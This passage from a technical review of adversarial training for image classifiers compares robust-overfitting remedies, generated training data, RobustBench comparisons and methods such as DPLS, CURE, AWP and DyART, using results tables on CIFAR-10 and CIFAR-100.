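where s is the difficulty, rescaled to run from 0 for the easiest image to 1 for the hardest. With λ = 0.5, the easiest image keeps a one-hot label and the hardest gets 50% for its correct class. An image halfway between them gets 75%, with just under 3% for each of the nine other classes. The method records errors on clean images until epoch 90 and then applies the new labels, ten epochs before the learning rate drops.

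The table compares DPLS on CIFAR-10 with removing the hardest tenth of the images and with uniform smoothing of about the same average strength.

| Change at epoch 90 | Min-max, standard | Min-max, robust | TRADES, standard | TRADES, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% | 85.66% | 54.08% |
| Remove the hardest tenth | 86.44% | 52.56% | 84.07% | 54.64% |
| Uniform smoothing | 86.96% | 51.99% | 86.32% | 54.02% |
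| DPLS | 87.13% | 54.03% | 85.36% | 55.19% |

Uniform smoothing made almost no difference to robust accuracy, so the gain from DPLS depends on which images get the softer labels. With the min-max objective, the gain in robust accuracy was 3.5 points on the five hardest classes and one point on the other five.

In longer runs, DPLS reached 53.98% and temporal ensembling 52.84%. Adding weight averaging to DPLS raised its figure to 55.91%.

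These accounts of robust overfitting overlap a good deal. An image near a boundary is hard to learn, and a small perturbation can also put its correct label in doubt. All three accounts predict that softer labels should help and that overfitting should lessen with smaller perturbation budgets, so those results are not evidence for one account over the others. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, goes further and argues that ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting all involve excessive memorisation of particular training patterns.

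The papers differ on whether to keep the hard images. Dong, Xu and colleagues argue against filtering out suspect images because adversarial training needs the data. Their own test of a filtering method had mixed results, lowering peak robust accuracy under ten-step PGD from 52.6% to 51.3% but raising it under AutoAttack from 47.7% to 49.6%. The AutoAttack result is more consistent with the pruning experiments than their explanation is.

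### How extra data changes the training curve

The most direct evidence on extra data comes from a run in which Rice and colleagues filled half of each batch from a set of 500,000 pseudo-labelled images that Carmon and colleagues had selected. The smoothed curve of robust test accuracy stayed roughly flat after the network had fitted its training images. The unsmoothed curve was very noisy, with accuracy varying over a range of almost ten points between epochs. This variation accounts for most of the seven-point difference between the best and final figures in the earlier table.

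Extra images also delay the peak, as the data-reduction experiments on CIFAR-10 showed. One likely reason is that the network sees each extra image less often and has fewer chances to memorise it. The table shows the average number of times each image is used, calculated from Wang and colleagues' settings.

| Run | Uses of each real image | Uses of each generated image |
|---|---|---|
| No generated images, 400 epochs | 400 | none |
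| 1 million generated, 400 epochs | 120 | 14 |
| 20 million generated, 2,400 epochs | 480 | 5 |
| 50 million generated, 2,000 epochs | 400 | 1.6 |

This would help explain why longer training improves results only with generated images. The real images appear at least as often in the two longest runs as in the run without generated images, but they make up only a fifth of each batch, which evidently limits the harm from memorising them.

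Without extra data, a larger network still overfits. Rice and colleagues varied the width of a 28-layer WideResNet. At width factor 20, robust accuracy fell 7.0 points, from a peak of 58.2% to 51.2% at the end of training, compared with a fall of 8.2 points at width factor 10. The wider network was more robust both at its peak and at the end, so overfitting is no reason to choose a small network.

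Larger networks trained on tens of millions of generated images show no sign of the late decline in accuracy returning at the training lengths tried so far. The large vision transformer of Wu, Song and colleagues, for example, did best in its longest run. However, the published accuracies are for finished networks, and these can hide a late decline if the developer kept the best weights from earlier in the run.

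Hard images still matter a little when data are plentiful. With a million generated images, DPLS raised robust accuracy from 57.26% to 57.81%, half the gain it gave with TRADES on CIFAR-10 alone. Smoothing only the labels of the generated images gave most of this improvement.

### Setting the stopping point

The 1,000 held-out images should be real, labelled and absent from every stage of training. If a pseudo-labeller or generator has been trained on them, they are no longer a fair test of the final network. Setting them aside removes little training data, and in the test by Rice and colleagues, the epoch chosen using held-out images was almost as good as the best one.

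A developer can then proceed as follows:

1. After each epoch, run ten-step PGD on the held-out images and save the weights if robust accuracy is the highest so far.
2. Continue well past the first drop in the learning rate, since accuracy usually jumps there before it declines.
3. If the best epoch is close to the end of the run, try a longer run. This is most likely to help with a large generated set.
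4. Test the saved weights once on the test set with AutoAttack.

With 1,000 held-out images, a robust accuracy near 53% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. That is precise enough to detect a fall of seven or eight points, but not to choose between epochs that differ by half a point. A larger held-out set is useful with pseudo-labelled data because accuracy varies a lot between epochs, which makes the choice of epoch matter more.

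PGD can also mislead a developer who uses softened labels. On SVHN, DPLS with the min-max objective raised robust accuracy under PGD from 52.9% to 76.5%, but robust accuracy under adaptive auto attack rose only from 35.2% to 42.0%. Lee and colleagues noticed that this resembled gradient masking. Occasionally testing the model on the held-out images with a stronger attack would reveal such a gap before the run ends.

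## Judging where a gain in robustness comes from

A record for robust accuracy can come from a better training method, more images, a larger network, a longer training run or a weaker test, and developers often change several of these at once. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2021) warns that researchers comparing defences tend to overlook even basic training settings.

### How RobustBench counts extra data

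RobustBench ranks networks by the lowest robust accuracy that any accepted attack has found. Its maintainers run AutoAttack on each network and invite others to submit stronger attacks. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, make random choices while classifying, or solve an optimisation problem for every image, because standard attacks often fail on these classifiers even when they are not robust.

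One column of the list shows whether a network used extra data. Croce and colleagues added it because extra data gives a clear advantage in both standard and robust accuracy. In practice, the column counts only collected images. The WRN-94-16 of Bartoldson and colleagues led the copy of 2 April 2026 with 73.71%. It used 300 million generated images, but the column shows no extra data for it. A note under the paper's title mentions the generated images.

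The rule has some justification, because the CIFAR-10 generator that Wang and colleagues used had learned only from the benchmark's own training images. But the column groups a network trained on hundreds of millions of images with one trained on 50,000.

The best RobustBench entry trained without extra images, collected or generated, is a WRN-34-20 from *Data filtering for efficient adversarial training* (2024), which ranks 38th with 58.09% robust accuracy. All 37 entries above it used extra images or started from a network trained on them. The leader is 15.62 points ahead, but it also has about twice as many parameters and a different training method, so the extra images do not explain the whole gap.

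### One network with different images

Comparing results for a single architecture removes the effect of network size. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained a WRN-70-16 without extra data and then with collected images. Later papers trained the same network on images from the diffusion models DDPM and EDM. An epoch is again 50,000 images, and the 400 epochs for collected images are the 2020 paper's default.

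| Extra images | Epochs | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Collected | 400 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 1 million from EDM | 400 | 91.98% | 65.54% |
| 100 million from DDPM | 2,000 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million from EDM | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Robust accuracy rises by 8.73 points with collected images and by another 4.82 with 50 million EDM images. However, the EDM run processed 100 million images in total, compared with 10 million in the run without extra data, so it took about ten times the compute.

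The other rows help to separate these effects. With 400 epochs, a million EDM images and the collected images give almost the same robust accuracy, so generated images are not clearly better at that scale. Their advantage is that a developer can make many more of them and train for longer. With 2,000 epochs and the same batch size, EDM images beat DDPM images by 4.6 points, even though there were half as many EDM images. Better image quality probably explains most of that difference. Some of it may come from labels, since each EDM image came with a class label, which added about 0.9 points over pseudo-labels on a smaller network.

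Wang and colleagues ran a controlled comparison with a WRN-28-10, keeping the batch size at 2,048 and selecting the best epoch of each run. At 400 epochs, adding 20 million generated images raised robust accuracy from 54.57% to 63.69%, and training on the same images for 2,400 epochs raised it to 67.31%. Of the 12.7-point gain, 9.1 points come from adding the images at equal training length and 3.6 from training six times as long. Those 3.6 points also depend on the images, because longer training doesn't help without them.

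Less visible settings, such as batch size, can also matter. With five million generated images, increasing the batch size from 128 to 2,048 added 1.6 points. That is nearly as much as the 1.8 points gained in another experiment by increasing the number of generated images from 500,000 to 50 million.

### Separating a new loss from new data

A developer can find out whether a new method or extra data caused a gain by testing each with and without the other. Gowal and colleagues did this in 2020 with a WRN-28-10 network and three training losses, including MART, which treats misclassified images differently from correctly classified ones.

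| Training loss | CIFAR-10 only | With 500,000 collected images | Gain from images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max objective | 50.80% | 58.41% | 7.6 |
| TRADES | 51.91% | 59.45% | 7.5 |
| MART | 51.93% | 58.25% | 6.3 |

TRADES adds about one point with or without the extra images. MART does as well as TRADES on CIFAR-10 alone but loses its advantage when there are more images, so a comparison on CIFAR-10 alone would not have shown this difference. The gain from the extra images is slightly uncertain because the runs that used them processed twice as many images in total.

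Gowal and colleagues repeated the min-max runs ten times and found a standard deviation of about 0.25 points. Two runs of the same recipe can therefore easily differ by half a point, which is more than the improvement some papers report.

Better methods have also produced large gains without extra data. On RobustBench, the best robust accuracy for a WRN-34-10 trained on CIFAR-10 alone rose from 44.04% in 2018 to 53.08% with TRADES in 2019, 56.17% in 2020 and 58.04% in 2022. This 14-point gain is about as large as the WRN-70-16's gain from extra images and longer training combined. Some of the improvement came from early stopping, and the runs differ in length, but the network and the 50,000 images stayed the same. Most of this progress came before 2021. Since then, records have depended mainly on generated images.

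### Generated images that resemble the test set

Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RobustBench*, question whether generated images improve robustness as much as the benchmark suggests. They compare images by their features, the numbers that a network computes from a picture, so two images can be similar even if their pixels differ. They report three findings:

- Generated images are significantly more similar to the test set than the original training images are.
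- The test images that benefit most from generated data are the ones with the highest similarity scores.
- Training on a small fraction of the generated images, such as the 1% most similar to the test images, can give robustness comparable to training on the whole set.

Pan and colleagues call this an "Implicit Information Advantage", because a network effectively trains on near-duplicates of the test images. They think the similarity arises naturally when a generator produces so many random images, and they do not claim that anyone copied test images. They conclude that current benchmarks may overestimate how well robustness generalises, and they call for revised test procedures and greater transparency.

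The findings do not show that test images leaked into training. A generator that has seen only training images cannot copy a test image. If it produces something very similar, it has learned from the training images what such images look like, which is a form of generalisation. The nearest match to any test image will usually be closer among 50 million images than among 50,000, and the same would be true for a new test set from the same source.

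The link between similarity and robustness also has an innocent explanation. Classifiers generally do better on pictures that resemble their training images, so the same pattern would probably appear if the extra images were new photographs. Sehwag and colleagues found a benefit from similarity to real images in general. They sorted six million DDPM images into ten equal groups by how easily a trained discriminator could tell them from real ones, then trained a ResNet-18 on each group together with the CIFAR-10 training images. Robust accuracy was up to four points higher with the most realistic group than with the least realistic.

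The 1% result is harder to interpret because it depends on choosing images by their similarity to the test set. A developer could not legitimately select images this way, and a network trained on all the generated images did not benefit from the selection. The result shows that a few well-chosen images can be enough for a known set of test images, but not that the full set inflated any network's score.

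How surprising the result is also depends on the size of the full set. If the full set has 50 million images, one per cent is 500,000, and in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, training on 500,000 images chosen without the test set came within two points of the result for 50 million. If the full set has a million images, one per cent is 10,000. Matching the full set with so few would be remarkable, since 50,000 generated images gave only 55.71%, compared with 63.35% for the million.

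A direct test would use new photographs, collected in the same way as CIFAR-10 and never used in training. If generated images brought a smaller gain on the new photographs than on the original test set, their benefit as measured on the benchmark would be too high. An easier check would be to hold back some training images from both the generator and the classifier. If generated images were no more similar to the official test images than to the held-back images, they would give no special advantage on the official test set.

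This defence does not automatically apply to generators trained on outside data, such as the ImageNet generator that Wang and colleagues used for TinyImageNet. Someone has to check that the training images for such a generator do not include the test images.

A narrower version of the warning is reasonable even for CIFAR-10. A generator trained on CIFAR-10 supplies more pictures like those in the benchmark, so a higher score is weak evidence of robustness on photographs from other sources.

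### Gains that disappear under stronger attacks

Some developers add a component to a network that is already robust. The new component can interfere with the attack, so the comparison is not ideal even though the data and most of the network stay the same. MeanSparse, for example, suppresses small deviations of a network's internal values from their average. Another method adds a neural ODE block, which computes its output by solving a differential equation. The table gives robust accuracies from RobustBench's separate lists for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

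| Added component and original network | Original network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, WRN-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, RaWRN-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block, WRN-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, WRN-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

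Every modified network scores below the original under the strongest attack, although every addition appears to help under AutoAttack. The attackers replaced MeanSparse with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. For the neural ODE block, they included perturbations computed against the original network.

None of the apparent gains remained. However, the attacks were not equally tailored to all the original networks, so differences of half a point do not prove that a component does harm.

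A weak attack can also distort comparisons between training losses. Gowal and colleagues used MART to train a WRN-70-16 with collected images. The network scored 71.08% under 20-step PGD, but only 60.63% under their stronger set of attacks.

### Checking a second dataset

Extra images also help on CIFAR-100. According to RobustBench, a WRN-70-16 reaches 30.03% robust accuracy without extra data, 36.88% with collected images and 42.66% with 50 million generated ones. The best entry that uses neither kind reaches 32.52%, about ten points below the result with generated images.

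Smaller differences between methods are less consistent across datasets, so a lead of one point on one dataset is poor evidence that a method is better in general. Some methods tested on WRN-34-10 without extra data rank differently on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) has 58.04%, *Data filtering for efficient adversarial training* 57.30% and *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2024) 57.09%. On CIFAR-100, their order is reversed, with 30.35%, 31.13% and 31.91% respectively. Other methods rank similarly on both datasets. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022), for example, is close to the best result for this network on each, with 57.81% on CIFAR-10 and 31.85% on CIFAR-100.

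### A checklist for fair comparisons

1. **Same data.** Count collected and generated images alike, and find out what the generator and pseudo-labeller learned from. Keep the test set out of every selection step.
2. **Same network.** Compare identical architectures, including the activation function. If the new method needs a particular architecture, train the old method on it too.
3. **Same compute.** Match the total number of images processed and the number of attack steps, and tune both methods equally carefully. Let each one stop at its own best epoch on held-out images, and repeat the runs if the difference is below one point.
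4. **Adaptive attacks.** Start with AutoAttack, then design an attack around whatever the new method changes. For an added component, include perturbations made against the original network.
5. **A second dataset.** Repeat the comparison there with the settings chosen on the first, or tune both methods again.

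## The criticism that these methods ignore how the model learns

In the methods described so far, a developer chooses the images and the network in advance, and training updates every weight at every step. Gowda and colleagues criticise this approach in their review of earlier work, writing that techniques based on additional data, larger networks or ensembles "do not examine the learning patterns to perform adaptive training". They prefer to decide at each step which weights to update.

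They make the criticism in one sentence and never test it directly, since their comparisons include no network trained on extra images. They support it with a study of how one network changes between ordinary and adversarial training, and with the method they developed from that study.

### Retraining part of a network

ResNet-18 has four blocks of layers and a final classifier layer. Gowda and colleagues first trained the network on clean CIFAR-10 images. They then reset some of its blocks to random weights and trained those blocks adversarially, with all other weights frozen. They tried nine combinations of blocks.

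Retraining only the first block gave low standard and robust accuracy. Retraining later blocks gave higher accuracy, which the researchers attribute to useful features in the frozen early layers. Retraining the second and third blocks worked best. This network did better on both clean and attacked images than one with full adversarial training, although its first and last blocks were never trained on attacked images. The results were similar when the researchers continued training the blocks from their existing weights instead of resetting them.

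They also compared the network's internal representations of clean and attacked images using centred kernel alignment, a similarity measure that is close to 1 when two sets of features match. The representations differed greatly in the ordinary network. After full adversarial training, they matched in the early layers but diverged in the last ones. Retraining only the later blocks gave a closer match.

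Robust overfitting also depended on which blocks were retrained. It was obvious after full adversarial training. Retraining only early blocks reduced it, but those networks were not very accurate to begin with. Robust accuracy stayed fairly stable when the two middle blocks were retrained and declined when the last two were.

The study suggests that updating every weight can overwrite useful features. However, it covers only one small network on one dataset, and which blocks did best depends on the measure. Retraining the last two blocks brought the representations closer together, but the network still overfitted, so closer representations alone do not explain why the middle blocks worked best.

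### How CURE works

The method that came out of this study, CURE (conserve, update, revise), selects individual weights instead of whole blocks. It starts from a network with ordinary training and keeps a second, averaged copy of the weights, which the researchers call the revision model. Each training step has five parts:

1. Run PGD to find the perturbation δ that most changes the network's prediction for each image, as in TRADES.
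2. Score every weight by how strongly it affects the loss on clean and attacked images.
3. With a probability of 20%, move the revision model slightly towards the current weights.
4. Compute the training loss and its gradient.
5. In each layer, set the gradient to zero for the p% of weights with the lowest scores, and update the rest.

The score, which Gowda and colleagues call robust gradient prominence, is

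$$\mathrm{RGP}(w) = \alpha\left\|\frac{\partial L(\theta,x,y)}{\partial w}\right\| + (1-\alpha)\left\|\frac{\partial L(\theta,x+\delta,y)}{\partial w}\right\|$$

For ResNet-18, α is 0.1, so the gradient on attacked images counts nine times as much as the gradient on clean ones. A weight with a clean gradient of 0.5 and an attacked gradient of 0.1 scores 0.14, while a weight with those values reversed scores 0.46 and is more likely to change. The mask freezes 30% of the weights in ResNet-18 and 50% in WRN-34-10. Because the scores change at every step, a weight frozen at one step can change at the next.

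The revision model is a moving average with a decay of 0.999. Since it changes at only about one step in five, it covers roughly five times as many training steps as an ordinary average with the same decay. The full loss is

$$L(\theta,x,y) + \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big) + \gamma\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(f_{\mathrm{rev}}(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(f_{\mathrm{rev}}(x+\delta)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

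The terms before the bracket are the TRADES loss with β = 1. The terms inside it train the network to match the revision model's outputs on clean and attacked images.

### CURE under AutoAttack

The table gives results from Gowda and colleagues for CIFAR-10 without extra data. ST-AT, a 2023 method, trains on adversarial examples together with nearby images that have an unusually low loss. LAS-AT uses a second network to choose the attacks.

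| Method | WRN-34-10, standard | WRN-34-10, robust | ResNet-18, standard | ResNet-18, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.73% | 52.95% | 82.41% | 48.37% |
| LAS-AT | 85.24% | 53.58% | 82.39% | 49.94% |
| ST-AT | 84.92% | 53.54% | 83.10% | 50.50% |
| CURE | 87.05% | 52.10% | 86.76% | 49.69% |

CURE has the highest standard accuracy of the four on both networks, by two to four points, but never the highest robust accuracy, and on WRN-34-10 its robust accuracy is below that of TRADES. Gowda and colleagues rank methods by the harmonic mean of standard and robust accuracy. CURE ranks first on both networks when robust accuracy is measured with C&W, a 2017 attack. With AutoAttack, its score on WRN-34-10 is 65.19, almost the same as TRADES at 65.17 and below LAS-AT at 65.79.

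The paper also gives two AutoAttack figures for the min-max objective on WRN-34-10, 44.04% in one table and 53.42% in another. The lower figure matches RobustBench's result for the original 2018 network. Compared with the min-max result that has the higher figure, CURE's robust accuracy is 1.3 points lower and its standard accuracy is about one point higher. RobustBench's April 2026 list does not include CURE.

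An experiment with ResNet-18 tested the mask and the revision model separately and together. The mask alone raised robust accuracy from 48.37% to 49.06% but lowered standard accuracy from 82.41% to 81.27%. The revision model alone raised standard accuracy by 0.9 points and lowered robust accuracy by 1.0 points. Only the combination raised both, to 86.76% standard accuracy and 49.69% robust accuracy. The starting figures match the paper's TRADES results, so the comparison may also include the effect of a different β.

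Freezing more weights mainly protects standard accuracy. Freezing 30% of the weights instead of 10% raised standard accuracy from 85.15% to 86.76% but lowered robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 55.65% to 54.92%.

CURE's clearest success is in reducing overfitting. A PreActResNet-18 trained with the min-max objective peaked at 48.21% accuracy under AutoAttack, then fell to 42.46% by the end of training. With CURE, accuracy was at its peak of 50.23% when training ended, so a developer could decide when to stop without using held-out images.

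### Perturbing the weights

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) also grew out of measurements made during training. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) measured how much the loss on attacked images changes when all the weights move a little in a random direction. They call the loss landscape flat if the loss changes little and sharp if it changes a lot. Earlier researchers had found no clear link between flatness and robustness because they reused the same adversarial examples for every shifted network. Wu, Xia and Wang instead ran a new attack on each shifted network.

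In a 200-epoch run with PreActResNet-18, robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 103. The landscape was flat until then and became sharper as the gap between training and test robustness widened. TRADES, early stopping and robust self-training with extra images all produced flatter landscapes than training to the end with the min-max objective. But a flat landscape alone does not ensure high test robustness. Early stopping gave the flattest landscape but not the highest test robustness, because the network had not yet fitted the training images well.

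AWP makes flatness part of the objective by adding an attack on the weights:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|\theta_l\|}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta+v,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

Here v is the change to the weights and l is the layer index. With the usual setting of γ = 0.005, the norm of the change to each layer is at most 0.5% of the norm of that layer's weights. The developer first perturbs the images with PGD, then moves the weights one step in the direction that most raises the loss on the whole batch. The developer then computes the gradient at the shifted weights and uses it to update the original weights. The extra step adds about 8% to the training time.

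With PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, AWP raised robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 44.4% to 54.7% at the end of training, but only from 52.8% to 55.4% at the best epoch. About three quarters of the gain at the end comes from avoiding a decline that early stopping would also avoid. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) likewise attributes AWP's benefit mainly to suppressing robust overfitting. It reports that large weight perturbations lower even the peak robust accuracy, because resisting them takes up capacity needed to resist attacks on the images.

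### Giving more weight to images near the boundary

Other methods change how much each image counts during training. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* that adversarial training uses up a network's capacity, because the network has to fit a whole region around every image. In their experiments, even large networks hardly reached zero error on attacked training images within 100 epochs. They conclude that training should concentrate on images near the decision boundary, which are the easiest to attack.

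Their method, GAIRAT, estimates an image's distance from the boundary by the number of PGD steps, κ, that the attack needs to fool the network. With a maximum of K steps, the weight of the image is

$$\omega = \frac{1+\tanh\big(\lambda + 5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

With K = 10 and λ = 0, an image that fails after three steps gets a weight of 0.98, and one that lasts seven steps gets 0.02. An image that withstands all ten has almost no influence on training. GAIRAT rescales the weights within each batch and can weight all images equally early in training, when the distances are not very informative.

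Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the step count with the actual distance, which they call the margin R, and measured how it changes during training. Let φ be the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, and let x̂ be the nearest point to the image where φ is zero. The speed at which the boundary moves away from the image is then

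$$s = \frac{\nabla_\theta\,\phi(\hat x)\cdot\theta'(t)}{\|\nabla_x\,\phi(\hat x)\|_1}$$

The numerator is the rate at which the weight update θ′ raises φ at that point, and the denominator is how steeply φ changes with the input. If an update raises φ by 0.02 and the denominator is 5, the boundary moves away by 0.004, or about 1/255.

Xu and colleagues applied one step of adversarial training to a ResNet-18 and computed how fast the decision boundary moved relative to each correctly classified image in the batch. The boundary moved closer to about 29% of the images with a margin below 8/255, even though the update was computed from those same images. This share was nearly the same whether the network had started with ordinary or adversarial training. In full training runs, it fell over time but never reached zero.

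Their method, DyART, trains on the margins directly. It adds a cost to the ordinary loss for every correctly classified image whose margin is below a limit r₀:

$$h(R) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,e^{-\alpha R} \quad \text{for } R < r_0$$

Widening a small margin reduces the loss more than widening a large one by the same amount. To save computation, DyART uses a smoothed boundary that always lies slightly closer to the image than the real one. On the network with ordinary training, among images with margins below 4/255, DyART cut the share whose margins were shrinking from 29.2% to 15.3%.

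Xu and colleagues also trained earlier methods with a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, using weight averaging and early stopping. MAIL is a reweighting method like GAIRAT, but it estimates how close an image is to the decision boundary from the gap between the network's output scores.

| Method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max objective | 85.65% | 53.20% |
| TRADES | 82.92% | 54.28% |
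| AWP | 84.27% | 53.92% |
| MAIL with TRADES | 83.96% | 50.14% |
| GAIRAT | 86.59% | 38.16% |
| DyART | 85.55% | 54.69% |

GAIRAT's robust accuracy is 15 points below that of the min-max objective it modifies, and MAIL lowers TRADES's robust accuracy by four points. One likely reason is that images that withstand PGD in training get too little weight for the model to resist stronger attacks on them. Xu and colleagues add that neither the step count nor the score gap reliably measures the real distance to the decision boundary.

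DyART leads TRADES by 0.4 points in robust accuracy and 2.6 in standard accuracy, but its priority on small margins does not explain the lead in robust accuracy. At α = 3, the setting in the table, an image with a margin of 8/255 counts 91% as much as one at the boundary. At α = 0, where all margins below the limit count equally, robust accuracy was 54.78%, which differs from the result at α = 3 by no more than the variation between runs. Raising α to 8 lowered robust accuracy to 53.93% but improved accuracy on clean images and against smaller perturbations.

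### Giving less weight to the same images

Methods that soften the labels of hard examples are based on the opposite view, that images near the boundary need gentler treatment. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, tested how much these images matter. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and defined boundary images as those the network classified correctly but that an attack of less than 0.8/255 could make it misclassify. They then weakened or removed the perturbations for one group of training images at a time.

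Doing this to the boundary images hardly changed robust accuracy, and a mild perturbation improved standard accuracy. Doing it to the other images sharply reduced robustness. The researchers conclude that neither the weight nor the perturbation of boundary images matters much for robustness. However, their threshold is a tenth of the usual budget, so there may have been too few boundary images to have much effect.

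Their training method, RAAT, combines weaker perturbations for boundary images with a new consistency term. It makes two randomly altered copies of an image, x₁ and x₂, attacks each to get x₁′ and x₂′, and blends the results:

$$\ell\Big(f_\theta\big(\lambda x_1' + (1-\lambda)x_2'\big),\; \lambda f_\theta(x_1) + (1-\lambda) f_\theta(x_2)\Big)$$

The prediction for the blend of attacked copies should equal the same blend of the clean predictions. The aim is to let the network's internal response change gradually with the perturbation, as long as the final answer stays the same.

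The next table gives their AutoAttack comparison for PreActResNet-18. Some of the figures come from published work. ReBAT (2023) adjusts the balance between the trainer and the attacker, and RPAT (2025) encourages predictions to change smoothly as a perturbation grows.

| Method | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, standard | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging only | 83.50% | 49.89% | 57.26% | 25.83% |
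| AWP | 81.11% | 50.09% | 54.10% | 25.16% |
| ReBAT | 82.09% | 50.72% | 56.13% | 27.60% |
| RPAT | 82.27% | 50.75% | 56.43% | 27.63% |
| RAAT added to ReBAT | 82.76% | 51.65% | 56.92% | 28.08% |

RAAT improves on ReBAT in every column, by 0.5 to 0.9 points, but on CIFAR-10 it is only 1.8 points more robust than weight averaging alone. Its harmonic mean on CIFAR-10 is 63.6, the same as CURE's on this type of network, although the two results come from different training code.

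### Testing the criticism

The criticism is largely accurate for the standard recipes. Robust self-training and the recipes for generated images update every parameter at each step and weight all images from the same source equally. Margins also shrink for 29% of vulnerable images, which suggests that a uniform update is partly counterproductive.

The criticism is less fair to the researchers who developed those recipes. In 2019, Carmon and colleagues isolated what pseudo-labels contributed, and Uesato and colleagues measured the harm from wrong labels and separated ordinary mistakes from instability under attack. Both groups examined what a network learns from each kind of data, though not which weights learn it. For ensembles, the criticism is wrong in some cases, since GAL measures how similar the members' gradients are throughout training.

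Extra data also changes the learning process that the critics want to study. Gowda and colleagues themselves list semi-supervised learning with extra images among the remedies for robust overfitting. Wu, Xia and Wang found that the same images flatten the loss landscape. A developer can therefore influence how a network learns by adding data, without deciding which weights to update.

A method that ignores how the model learns may still work better, so the size of the gains matters more than this criticism. Among PreActResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone, RAAT's 51.65% is the best result in the comparison by Wang, Ye and colleagues. RobustBench lists the same type of network at 56.66% with a million generated images and 58.50% with 100 million. The runs with generated images also used far more computation, but no method based on observing training has come close to these figures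 with the original 50,000 images.

The two literatures seldom overlap because of how researchers define a fair comparison. Wang, Ye and colleagues note that work on adversarial training conventionally excludes additional data. Yet the theorem behind their consistency term shows that, in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, new unlabelled inputs close the gap between standard and robust accuracy. In practice, they replace those inputs with altered copies of the labelled images, which are not independent new examples.

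### The same methods with extra data

AWP offers the best evidence on whether the gains from the two approaches are cumulative, because Wu, Xia and Wang applied it with and without extra images. All figures are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

| Training method | Network | Extra images | Without AWP | With AWP | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max objective | WRN-34-10 | none | 52.60% | 54.04% | 1.4 |
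| TRADES | WRN-34-10 | none | 53.08% | 56.17% | 3.1 |
| MART | WRN-34-10 | none | 51.10% | 54.23% | 3.1 |
| ImageNet pre-training, then fine-tuning | WRN-28-10 | in pre-training only | 54.92% | 57.39% | 2.5 |
| Robust self-training | WRN-28-10 | 500,000 | 59.53% | 60.05% | 0.5 |

RobustBench lists the last network at 60.04%. AWP removes 6.6% of the remaining robust errors for TRADES but only 1.3% for robust self-training, which also uses the TRADES loss. The extra images also add less with AWP, 3.9 points instead of 6.5. If the two gains had added up, the result would have been about 62.6%.

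The most likely explanation is that the benefits of AWP and extra images overlap, because both reduce robust overfitting. This would also explain why AWP still helped after pre-training, since fine-tuning used only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and the network could overfit them.

However, the networks in this comparison differ in depth. The AutoAttack figures without AWP for TRADES and robust self-training also match those of the networks that other groups had published, so some of the 3.1 points may come from different training settings. Xu and colleagues reached 54.28% with TRADES on a smaller network, using weight averaging and early stopping. In their tests, AWP was slightly less robust than TRADES at 8/255, though it did better at smaller budgets. A gain of 0.5 points is also close to the variation between runs, which Wu, Xia and Wang put at up to 0.4.

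Ordinary training choices can matter more than AWP when extra images are available. Gowal and colleagues' 2020 WRN-28-10, which was also trained with collected images, reaches 62.76% on RobustBench, 2.7 points above the AWP network. GAIRAT reaches 59.64% with extra data at a slightly smaller perturbation budget, about the same as plain robust self-training.

Few such tests have used much larger sets of images. *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, which changes the training loss, reached 67.73% with a WRN-28-10 and 20 million generated images. The standard recipe reached 67.31% with the same network and number of images.

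DyART shows that a method based on boundary movement can be combined with generated images. Xu and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on ten million of them for 1,200 epochs, and robust accuracy rose from 54.69% to 63.89%. They did not train another method on the same images, but Wang, Pang and colleagues gained about as much, nine points, using the standard recipe with 20 million generated images and 400 epochs. DyART's standard accuracy was 93.69%, higher than the 92.44% of the standard network that has 67.31% robust accuracy. Xu and colleagues had not tuned DyART's settings for the larger dataset and expected tuning to improve its robustness.
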